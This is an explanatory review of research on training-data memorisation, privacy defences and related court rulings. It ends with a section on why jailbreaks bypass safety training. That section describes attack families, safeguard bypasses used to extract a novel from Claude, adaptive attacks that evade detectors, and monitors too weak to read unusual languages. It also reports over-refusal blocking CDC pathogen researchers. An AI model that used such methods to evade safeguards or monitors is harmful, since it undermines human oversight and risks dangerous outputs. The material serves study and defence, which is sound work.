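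Some memorisation helps models deal with rare cases, as Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. For example, a model may have learned about a rare drug interaction from only a handful of pages. However, the training objective does not distinguish between that interaction and someone's phone number.

### The 50-token test

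Researchers usually measure memorisation by checking whether a model can finish a passage from its training data. They take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 (about 38 words), and see whether it produces the next 50. They repeat this with many passages and report the share the model completes. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most studies count only exact matches.

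A memorisation test that requires an exact match under greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage because of a single token. Suppose a model is certain of 49 of a passage's 50 tokens, but gives the correct remaining token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong alternative 0.5. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token, so the test shows no memorisation. Sampling would produce the whole passage in 40% of tries, and the chance of producing it at least once in ten tries is more than 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰).

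The many-samples version of the test corrects for this. It counts a passage as extractable if the model has a probability of at least p of producing it at least once in n tries, where the researcher chooses n and p. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate this probability with the formula for rare outputs, without generating thousands of continuations.

A match is weak evidence of memorisation if the text is easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with similar passages from outside it. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the others. It can't have memorised text it never saw, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably just good prediction.

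Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a formal comparison. They score a suspected passage by its generation probability, score N control passages from outside the training data in the same way, and calculate

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspected passage, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A researcher who claims memorisation only at 0.01 or below will wrongly flag at most 1% of comparable passages that the model never saw. This guarantee holds only if the controls resemble the suspected passages.

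Controls can also expose a bad method. One published method searches for a short prompt that gets a model to produce a target sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a famous Wayne Gretzky quotation from Llama 2 13B. It worked equally well on a remark Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, which the model could not have memorised.

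### Why extraction undercounts memorisation

A model can memorise a passage and still almost never produce it. Cooper and colleagues applied their comparison to books and Llama 3.1 70B, using a similar book from outside the training data as the control. For one book, a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage was already too high to be explained by good guessing. This averages about 29% per token, which is high for prose the model has never seen. Even so, a user would need about 10²⁷ tries to see the passage. They reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries.

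Extraction may also fail because researchers use the wrong prompt. A model that memorised a phone number from a club newsletter may output it when given the text that precedes it, but not when asked for it directly. Chatbots are harder to test because their later training teaches them to respond to a passage instead of continuing it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, say that this makes the standard test generally ineffective on chatbots, although the memorised text is still in the weights. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a model has not memorised something.

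### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular document was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts its text unusually well. It can cause harm without revealing any of that text. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that person's diagnosis.

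Researchers usually report an AUC, which is the chance that a random training document gets a higher score than a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) shows how misleading an AUC can be. A simple classifier that counted words and never used the language model reached 0.97 on the WikiMIA benchmark. The training documents described earlier events than the others, so the classifier could identify them by their vocabulary. On a fairer benchmark, a similar classifier scored 0.65, and adding information from the model's outputs made no significant difference.

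A high AUC may therefore reflect the benchmark more than the model. A low AUC doesn't show that the model is safe either, because AUC is an average, and a model that leaks nothing about most people may still reproduce one person's address exactly.

### From planted secrets to ChatGPT

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, trace the study of memorisation with "canaries" to a 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues. A canary is a made-up secret, such as a random number, that researchers plant in the training data. They know that it appears nowhere else and how often the model saw it. The 2019 paper measured how well a model had memorised a canary by ranking it among all the secrets of the same form:

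exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

With a million possible secrets, a canary that the model ranks first has an exposure of about 20 bits, while one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit.

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that models also leak text that nobody planted. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Carlini's team generated text from GPT-2 in bulk and picked out the samples that looked memorised. They found hundreds of verbatim passages from the training data, some with names and contact details. A 2022 paper in the same line of research found that extraction increases with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length.

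In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extended this to a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT, with an attack that made it output training text. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers compared the outputs with a large collection of probably similar text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

A 2025 paper by Morris and colleagues, *How much can language models memorize?*, estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models could store. If the estimate also holds for larger models, one with 6.9 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits, or 3.1 gigabytes. Pythia 6.9B trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it has room for less than a tenth of a bit per token and can have memorised only a small part of its data. But a nine-digit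 phone number takes up only about 30 bits, and a model that stored nothing else would have room for some 800 million of them, so the limit on capacity does little to protect any one person.

### Whether larger models leak more

In August 2026, Maricato reported the most direct recent evidence that leakage of personal details grows with model size. The study tested four sizes of Pythia on the same 500 training documents, 300 containing an email address and 200 a phone number. Each model received the text just before the address or number and wrote 32 continuations per document. Maricato counted a leak if the exact address or number appeared in at least one continuation and the model did not also produce it after unrelated text. The second condition excludes strings that the model writes in many contexts, such as a widely used support address.

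| Parameters | Documents that leaked |
|---|---|
| 410 million | 5.6% |
| 1 billion | 8.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 12.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 16.6% |

At the largest size, 21.3% of the email addresses leaked, compared with 9.5% of the phone numbers. Leaks were about three times as common in code and configuration files (35.8%) as in prose (12.1%).

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, question whether such leaks are memories at all. A model that has just read the name Maria Lopez can guess that her address begins with "marialopez" without ever having seen it. They measured these hints in 32 languages by calculating how much of the target already appears in the prompt:

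cue = length of the longest string shared by prompt and target / length of the target

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a prompt that already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. The model reproduced almost none of the targets with a cue below 0.5.

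Maricato's count has a serious problem because the second condition can't detect guesses based on a person's name, since its unrelated text lacks the name as well as the rest of the document. Luo and colleagues found that models inferred email addresses from names whether or not the addresses were in the training data, contrary to Maricato's argument that a model could not reproduce an address from a document it had never seen. Some of the 16.6% may therefore be guesses, particularly among the email addresses, and larger models may just be better at guessing.

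Luo and colleagues may err in the other direction by concluding that real memorisation of personal details is rare. A model that has a hint may also have memorised the answer, but their control excludes such cases. They also gave the model only one attempt at each detail from the training text, using greedy decoding, whereas Maricato allowed 32 randomly sampled attempts. Repeating Maricato's test on comparable documents from outside the training data would help settle the matter, because any correct answers there would have to be guesses.

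### Size in fine-tuning

The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed. In a September 2026 paper, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the point where their error on held-out text was lowest, which is where a careful developer would stop training. They report no consistent effect of size on memorisation. On a collection of student essays, the largest model memorised the most when all sizes had the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and the least when its rate was lower. On medical cases, however, larger models memorised more, so the results don't show that size is harmless.

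Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, found a much clearer pattern in November. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ran the 50-token test. The share of memorised passages grew in proportion to between N^0.39 and N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the size of the model increased memorisation by 31% to 78%. Maricato's figures for pretraining imply an exponent of about 0.38, just below the fine-tuning range.

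The two fine-tuning papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Borkar and colleagues' standard recipe is one pass over a million passages at a set learning rate, and sharing a learning rate across sizes also made the largest model memorise the most student essays. The papers also used different measures. Borkar and colleagues counted exact copies of 50 tokens, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked whether a model assigned higher probability to secrets from its training data than to secrets it had not seen, so a model could show memorisation on one measure but not the other.

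In Borkar and colleagues' results, the choice of data affected memorisation more than model size did. A model with 1.4 billion parameters memorised 0.015% of passages from general web text but 4.6% of passages from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The pharmacy's old emails are probably more like Enron's than like general web text.

### Whether repetition predicts what leaks

Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports and then tried to extract patients' and doctors' names. How often a name appeared in the reports explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text, and how useful a name is for the model's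 task, matter more than frequency.

The 24% figure deserves some caution because the test gave the model the first letter of a name and counted a hit if its answer matched any name in the reports. The fine-tuned model scored 11,754 hits, but it had scored 9,638 before fine-tuning on the reports. Most of the hits may therefore be common German names that any model would produce, and repetition in the hospital's data can't explain those.

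Canaries provide a cleaner test because nobody can guess them. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues added 100 fake patients, each with an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib", to 5,000 synthetic medical records. They inserted each fake record 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times. More copies generally made the invented drug easier to recover, although each number of copies had a different group of 20 drugs, and some groups were harder than others from the start. Repetition therefore seems to increase memorisation, but it may not help much to predict which real names will leak.

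### One novel, four production models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether commercial chatbots can reproduce whole books. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue, then kept asking for more. They counted only matching stretches of at least 100 words, with small gaps allowed, and calculated

share recovered = words in matching stretches / words in the book

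Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards only for Claude and GPT-4.1.

Ahmed and colleagues got Claude to produce nearly all of four books, two of which were still in copyright. This is strong evidence of memorisation, since no model could produce thousands of consecutive words of a novel by chance. The study is much weaker evidence about books in general. It tested 13 books, most of which the researchers chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less.

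The percentages also can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run, generally the best one, and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects when it stopped, and the model may have memorised much more.

All four models are now well behind the current ones. Ahmed and colleagues informed the companies in September 2025, and by late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the researchers checked again in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

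### Deduplication

If repetition increases memorisation, removing duplicates from the training data should reduce it. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2022 paper that found a substantial reduction, but Maricato found none. Pythia 2.8B leaked the address or number in 12.8% of the 500 documents, and a version trained on deduplicated data leaked it in 14.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

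Deduplication may still be worthwhile despite this result. With only 500 documents, the test could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because both models trained on about 300 billion tokens even though deduplication had reduced the data from about 300 billion to 207 billion. The deduplicated model therefore saw each remaining document about one and a half times, which may have partly cancelled the benefit of removing the copies.

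Deduplication also misses details repeated across different documents, because it removes only near-identical documents. If an employee's phone number appears at the bottom of 200 different emails, all 200 copies may remain in the training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

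P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in the training. Suppose that without a customer's email in the data, the finished chatbot has a 0.1% chance of guessing her phone number when someone asks for it. With ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, the multiplier e^ε is about 7.4, so adding her email can raise this chance to at most 0.1% × 7.4 + 0.001%, or about 0.74%. With ε = 8, the multiplier is about 2,981 and the limit is about 298%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%.

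The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies gradients, which describe how each record would change the model's weights at a given step. It first shortens every gradient that exceeds a set length, so that no record can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to the combined gradient to hide the small effects that remain.

In practice, DP-SGD can protect training data better than its formal guarantee implies. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues used ε = 8 and found that the invented drugs stayed hard to recover, even those that appeared 64 times. The guarantee covers only one record at a time, and for 64 copies ε grows to 8 × 64 = 512, which again rules out nothing. The measured protection is encouraging, but the researchers could test only the attacks they tried, and a better one might succeed.

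Differential privacy makes the model less capable. In the same study, models trained with DP-SGD leaked much less than those fine-tuned in the ordinary way, but they learned less about medical records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only when most of the gains from fine-tuning were lost. A hospital might accept this loss, but a pharmacy that wants better answers about parcels could reasonably leave the customer emails out of the training data.

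### Stopping early and penalising memorisation

A developer can avoid some memorisation by stopping training when the error on held-out text is lowest. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments, this prevented much of it, because memorisation kept rising long after that point and levelled off at about ten times as many passes over the data.

Stopping training early does least to prevent memorisation when secrets are rare in the data. In one experiment, researchers mixed a few applicants with unguessable four-digit numbers into a large set of ordinary files. When these applicants made up 1% of the data, the model memorised their numbers far more than when it trained on the same applicants alone. The overall error kept falling as the model learned from the ordinary files, so training continued for several more passes, each of which exposed the model to the secrets again. A phone number in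 a customer's email is at similar risk, because the stopping point depends almost entirely on the rest of the text.

Their own remedy, called TRAP, splits the data in half and trains a reference model on one half. While the main model trains on the other half, the software compares the two on every token:

advantage = log P(token, main model) − log P(token, reference model)

Both models can learn that a phone number follows the word "call", so the main model has almost no advantage in predicting that. Only the main model was trained on this customer's digits, so its advantage on them grows, and TRAP penalises any advantage above a threshold. Nobody has to label the private details beforehand. TRAP removed most of the memorisation with little loss of quality and generally did better than differential privacy. However, it has no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against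 an attacker who adapts to it.

### Removing or rewriting private text

Developers can also remove risky text before they train. Borkar and colleagues built a classifier that predicts which passages a model will memorise, using measurements from the model before fine-tuning. Removing the passages with the highest predicted risk substantially reduced memorisation with almost no loss of quality. The classifier works best when memorisation is rare. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, checking the riskiest 1% of passages found 95% of the memorised ones in general web text, but only 7% in a collection of chatbot conversations. (About 4% of the conversation passages were memorised, so even a perfect classifier would have found only about a quarter of them in the top 1%.)

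Removing names and addresses is easier, but Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it did little to protect their canaries, because the filter left the invented drugs in place. They had more success using a language model to rewrite each record and replace its rare details with plausible fiction. This method leaked less than plain paraphrasing and reduced capability less than differential privacy did.

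In their own example, the rewritten record replaces "Mabsartinib" with imatinib, a real cancer drug, although the patient's only listed problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay. This hides the secret but has the drawback of giving the model a false medical record to learn from.

### Unlearning and output filters

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information. Szep and colleagues used a method that lowers the probability of chosen names, and tested it on other names. They also tried preference training, which teaches the model to prefer a version of the text with the names masked over the original. Both methods gave more consistent results than differential privacy and did considerably better when an attacker could sample 32 answers per prompt. On the discharge reports, differential privacy did best on one measure, reducing matches with any name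 in the data by more than 60%, but its results varied a lot between runs. Combining differential privacy with preference training did not give the advantages of both.

It is uncertain whether these methods erase anything. Preference training against toxic text mostly leaves the underlying ability in the weights, and names could likewise remain there. If so, later fine-tuning might make the model produce them again.

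An output filter blocks any answer that contains a string from a protected list. Maricato recommends this because a verbatim leak is easy to recognise, while changing the temperature had little effect on extraction. However, a filter can only catch what is on its list, and a list of every customer's phone number would itself be a target for theft. The filter could also miss a number written out in words, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

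### Copyright rulings on memorised text

In November 2025, a Munich court gave an early ruling on whether memorisation counts as copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about whether this amounted to copying them. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in reply to very simple questions, such as what a song's refrain was, and the court thought they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It decided that the model contained the lyrics in the legal sense, although GEMA could not show where in the weights they were.

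RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the court held that both the memorisation and the output infringed copyright. The court also rejected the defence based on the EU's text and data mining exception, which permits some copying for automated analysis. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only the nine lyrics and was not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

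The same Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in a compressed and slightly inaccurate form. It found infringement in the model's training, memorisation and outputs, and in the offering of the model. The ruling contradicts a British one in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

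The European Court of Justice may eventually settle some of these questions in a Hungarian case, Like Company v. Google. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records that an advocate general, who advises the court's judges, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026 that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse press articles in real time. The opinion concerns text that a chatbot fetches rather than text in its weights, so it may leave the Munich question open.

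US courts have considered the matter under fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In two 2025 rulings, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, they found that training a language model on books can be fair use, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that both judges remarked that the authors had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. The rulings therefore leave open what would happen if an author brought such evidence.

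Ahmed and colleagues found this evidence for at least a few books. Its legal weight may depend on how easily the text can be extracted. A developer whose chatbot recites a refrain when asked is in a worse legal position than one whose chatbot reproduces a novel only after someone has defeated its safeguards, although the text is in the model's weights in both cases.

### Personal data in the weights

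Data protection law raises the similar question of whether a model that has memorised someone's phone number contains personal data, even if it never reveals the number. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which is broad enough to include the number. KC and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has addressed when a model may count as anonymous. The Board's view is that the assessment must consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain such data through queries.

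KC and colleagues describe two positions on when a developer breaks the law. In the first, memorisation is already part of processing personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis even if the model never reveals the data. In the second, memorised data is like a database that nobody has broken into yet, and the developer's main duty is to prevent a leak. They take a middle position that memorisation needs a legal justification, and that the harm becomes more serious as the information becomes easier to obtain or reaches a setting where it doesn't belong.

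The GDPR also gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, but these rights are hard to apply to a model's weights. If a customer asks the pharmacy to delete her number, an employee can delete the row from the customer database, but the fine-tuned model has no corresponding row to delete.

Because the Board emphasises likelihood, the technical tests matter in law. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ is practically impossible to extract, unlike one that appears in 40% of tries. But those figures apply to a particular prompt, so a developer whose tests extracted nothing has shown only that the prompts it tried failed. A regulator would have to consider all the prompts that people might reasonably use.

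## Jailbreaks: why safety training can be bypassed

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge and skills in place, which is why Ahmed and colleagues could extract a novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet once they had bypassed its safeguards. The pharmacy's customer got help with a forbidden request just by rewording it. The model's weights were the same when it refused and when it answered, so apart from random sampling, the new wording must have caused the change.

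### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why safety training fails, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Researchers still use them to classify attacks.

Competing objectives are training aims that a prompt can set against each other. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict, because most requests are harmless. A jailbreak that exploits competing objectives makes the model more likely to comply without making the request less harmful.

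As a rough picture, suppose the log-odds of a refusal equal the push towards refusing minus the pull towards complying. If a plain request for dosage advice has a push of 5 and a pull of 2, the log-odds are 3, and the chatbot refuses 95% of the time. If a new wording raises the pull to 6 while the push from safety training stays at 5, the log-odds fall to −1, and the chatbot refuses only 27% of the time.

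Mismatched generalisation means pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training does. Pretraining text comes in so many languages and formats that developers cannot write refusals for every form a harmful request might take. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it.

More varied safety training should reduce the mismatch, but it can't remove the competition between objectives, since a chatbot with no tendency to follow instructions would be useless. Defences tend to work better against one cause than the other. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compared 20 methods of detecting jailbreaks, including their own. By their assessment, nine handle attacks that exploit competing objectives but not those that exploit mismatched generalisation.

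Published attacks belong to a few broad families. Some set the request in a fictional scene or give the model a role to play, and others disguise the form of the request. In a multi-turn attack, the user moves towards the forbidden subject over several messages. Automated attacks use software to try many variations. Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter the model itself.

### How little of the network refusal depends on

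In some models, refusal depends on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers switched off a few thousand neurons. The models then complied with harmful requests, and their general abilities hardly changed. In another experiment, removing a single direction from a model's internal activity disabled refusals.

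These experiments required access to the weights, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. But they suggest why a change of wording can have such a large effect. If refusal depends on a few features, a prompt only has to keep those features from activating for the model to answer as usual.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried to spread refusal across more of the network. They identified the neurons it depended on most and gradually switched them off during further training, starting with the most important. At the same time, they trained the model to prefer safe answers, so it had to learn to refuse using other parts of the network. Switching off all these neurons at once would have damaged the model's other abilities and made refusal harder to restore.

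They tested the method on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Attacks that switched off neurons became much less effective, even when they switched off three times as many as before. The models also resisted ordinary jailbreak prompts better, although the training included no examples of such attacks. This suggests that the narrow basis of refusal makes models vulnerable to prompts as well as to tampering.

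The success rate of some attacks fell by as much as 90%, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko left out attackers who fine-tune the model to undo its safety training. Anyone who can switch off neurons can also fine-tune the model, so the method doesn't make an open-weight model safe to release.

The first words of an answer also affect whether a model refuses, because every later token depends on them. A model will probably refuse if its answer opens with an apology and help if it opens by agreeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested an automated attack designed only to produce an agreeable opening and evade a detector. It succeeded in 81% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Both are small models from 2023, and newer models may be better at switching to a refusal partway through an answer.

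### Attack success rates and the number of attempts

Researchers usually report how vulnerable a model is as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that a judge counts as successful / all attempts

Two studies can report very different jailbreak success rates for the same model, partly because they count attempts differently. One may count every attempt separately, while another counts a jailbreak as successful if any of 100 attempts at the same request works.

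The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to break AI systems, reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 results give 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. After 100 attempts, the chances would be about 76% and 99.7%. The comparison between the models therefore depends on the number of attempts, since Neon is about four times as likely as Astra to be broken in one attempt but would be only about 1.3 times as likely to be broken within 100.

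The real chances may rise more slowly, because attempts are not independent and a company may suspend an account long before its hundredth.

### Cisco's test of 15 models

The length of the conversation can change the results even more. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for Cisco, which sells security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows seven of the models.

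| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Under multi-turn attack, GPT-5.4 fails about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 and three times as often as Nova 2 Lite, although it seems about as safe as Opus 4.5 and much safer than Nova 2 Lite when tested only with single prompts.

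The results for Amazon's Nova models are odd, though, because extra turns can't make a model safer against the same attacker, who could always stop after the first message. The two tests also use different requests and methods of attack, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone.

The two Grok rows are a cleaner comparison because they show one model under the same tests, with only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. If the pharmacy bought a chatbot built on this model, it might never learn which setting the supplier had chosen.

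The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of strategy. Averaged over all the models, success rates for the five main strategies ranged only from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. For each strategy, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

The 88% figure is one model's rate across many kinds of request, although The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* put it in a headline about biological weapons. According to the same article, Cisco researchers got information on such weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. In the single-prompt test, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice got through most often.

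Conley and Chang also chose many of their prompts because they were hard to resist, and they tested the models without the filters that a finished product would have. Their figures therefore don't estimate how often ordinary users, or even attackers, succeed against a product. They are more useful for comparing models, at least where the differences are large.

### Judges and their errors

Researchers also have to decide whether each attack worked. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase, even if the answer was harmless rambling. Some researchers used toxicity classifiers instead, but these can miss a dangerous answer written in neutral language. Most researchers now use a language model as the judge, usually with written instructions on what counts as success.

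Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges on answers that people had labelled. One dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers from four older models. The other, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, so it contains more of the difficult cases. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model. Mu used the same model for all five to compare the methods rather than the underlying models, and chose an uncensored one so that the judge wouldn't refuse to assess harmful text.

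The best judge on both datasets was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. StrongReject came second. It first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The judge from JailbreakBench gives a single overall verdict and agreed with people less often. Mu's percentages for JailMeter-Eva imply these counts:

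| Judge | Agreement with people | Counted as jailbreaks | False alarms | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 73 | – | – |
| JADES | 95.2% | 77 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongReject | 93.0% | 80 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 85 | 30 | 18 |

The attack success rate was 22% according to the human labels and would be 26% according to JailbreakBench's judge. The judge misclassified 48 of the 330 answers, but the two rates are close because its missed jailbreaks partly cancel its false alarms.

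The errors are less likely to cancel when a model is either very safe or very unsafe. In general,

measured rate = true rate × share of jailbreaks caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

On these answers, JailbreakBench's judge caught 75% of the jailbreaks and raised false alarms on about 12% of the rest. With the same error rates, it would report about 12% for a model whose true rate was 1%, and about 50% for a model whose true rate was 60%. A weak judge can thus make a safe model look worse and an unsafe one look better. (The effect should be smaller for a model that mostly gives plain refusals, because these are easier to judge.)

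There is some reason to doubt this ranking of the judges. The JADES team created JailbreakQR, and the team behind JailMeter, another of the six judges, created JailMeter-Eva. Each team may have built its own idea of a successful jailbreak into its data. But JADES also ranked first on JailMeter-Eva, so such a bias can't fully explain its lead. Both datasets are also in English, and their answers come from old models.

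Mu also counted as successes the answers in JailbreakQR that people had labelled "partially successful". A stricter study could exclude them and report a lower rate for the same answers.

A judge may also be more accurate on some models than on others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, compares its automated judge with human reviewers. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 21 of 85 successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4 of 87 other answers. On Claude Opus 4.7, it wrongly flagged none of 100 answers, but the sample contained no successful jailbreaks, so it can't show how many the judge would have missed.

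### Several layers of safeguards

Because attackers can get past safety training, companies add other safeguards around the model. An input classifier screens the user's message, and an output classifier screens the answer. Companies also monitor accounts for repeated suspicious requests so they can ban the people making them. Some pay outsiders to report new jailbreaks and then try to block them.

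Zhang, Zhao and colleagues combine the success of an attack with the success of a detector in one formula:

undetected success rate = attack success rate × (1 − share of attacks detected)

If an attack works on the model 10% of the time and the detector catches 90% of attacks, 1% succeed undetected. The true rate is higher if the attacks that work on the model are also the ones the detector tends to miss.

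An attacker who knows how a detector works can design jailbreaks that evade it. HiddenDetect, for example, compares a model's internal activity with a direction linked to refusal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of the model and the detector. On Llama 2, 81% of all their attacks worked and 78% worked and went undetected, so HiddenDetect caught only about 4% of the successful attacks.

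Their own detector checks, at each layer of the model, which known harmless prompts a new prompt most resembles. A harmless prompt stays close to other harmless ones throughout, while a jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones. When an attacker knew how the detector worked, it still caught 85% of the attacks on Vicuna. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested their own method on a small model, and other people may find better attacks.

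A classifier can also fail because it is less capable than the model it protects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out that a user and a strong model may be able to communicate in a language that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Improving only the model could therefore make the system easier to attack.

Account monitoring combines evidence from many messages, so no single message has to be convincing. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of harmless messages and 50% of jailbreak attempts, and the company investigates any account with at least five flags in 20 messages. If the flags are independent, the company would investigate about 0.3% of innocent users and more than 99% of attackers.

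However, monitoring may come too late. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade to the model. OpenAI banned the accounts involved, but the users already had the information, which experts who examined some of the conversations judged dangerously accurate. An attacker can also open a new account.

### Wrongly refused requests and extra computing

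Safeguards also block people who mean no harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A parent at a pharmacy might ask how many tablets would be dangerous for a toddler. Such questions share words with harmful ones, so a classifier that relies on those words will flag them.

Specialists are probably affected most, because their ordinary work involves dangerous subjects. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Account monitoring could make this worse. The calculation above assumed that innocent users are flagged at random, but a toxicologist might set off the classifier repeatedly.

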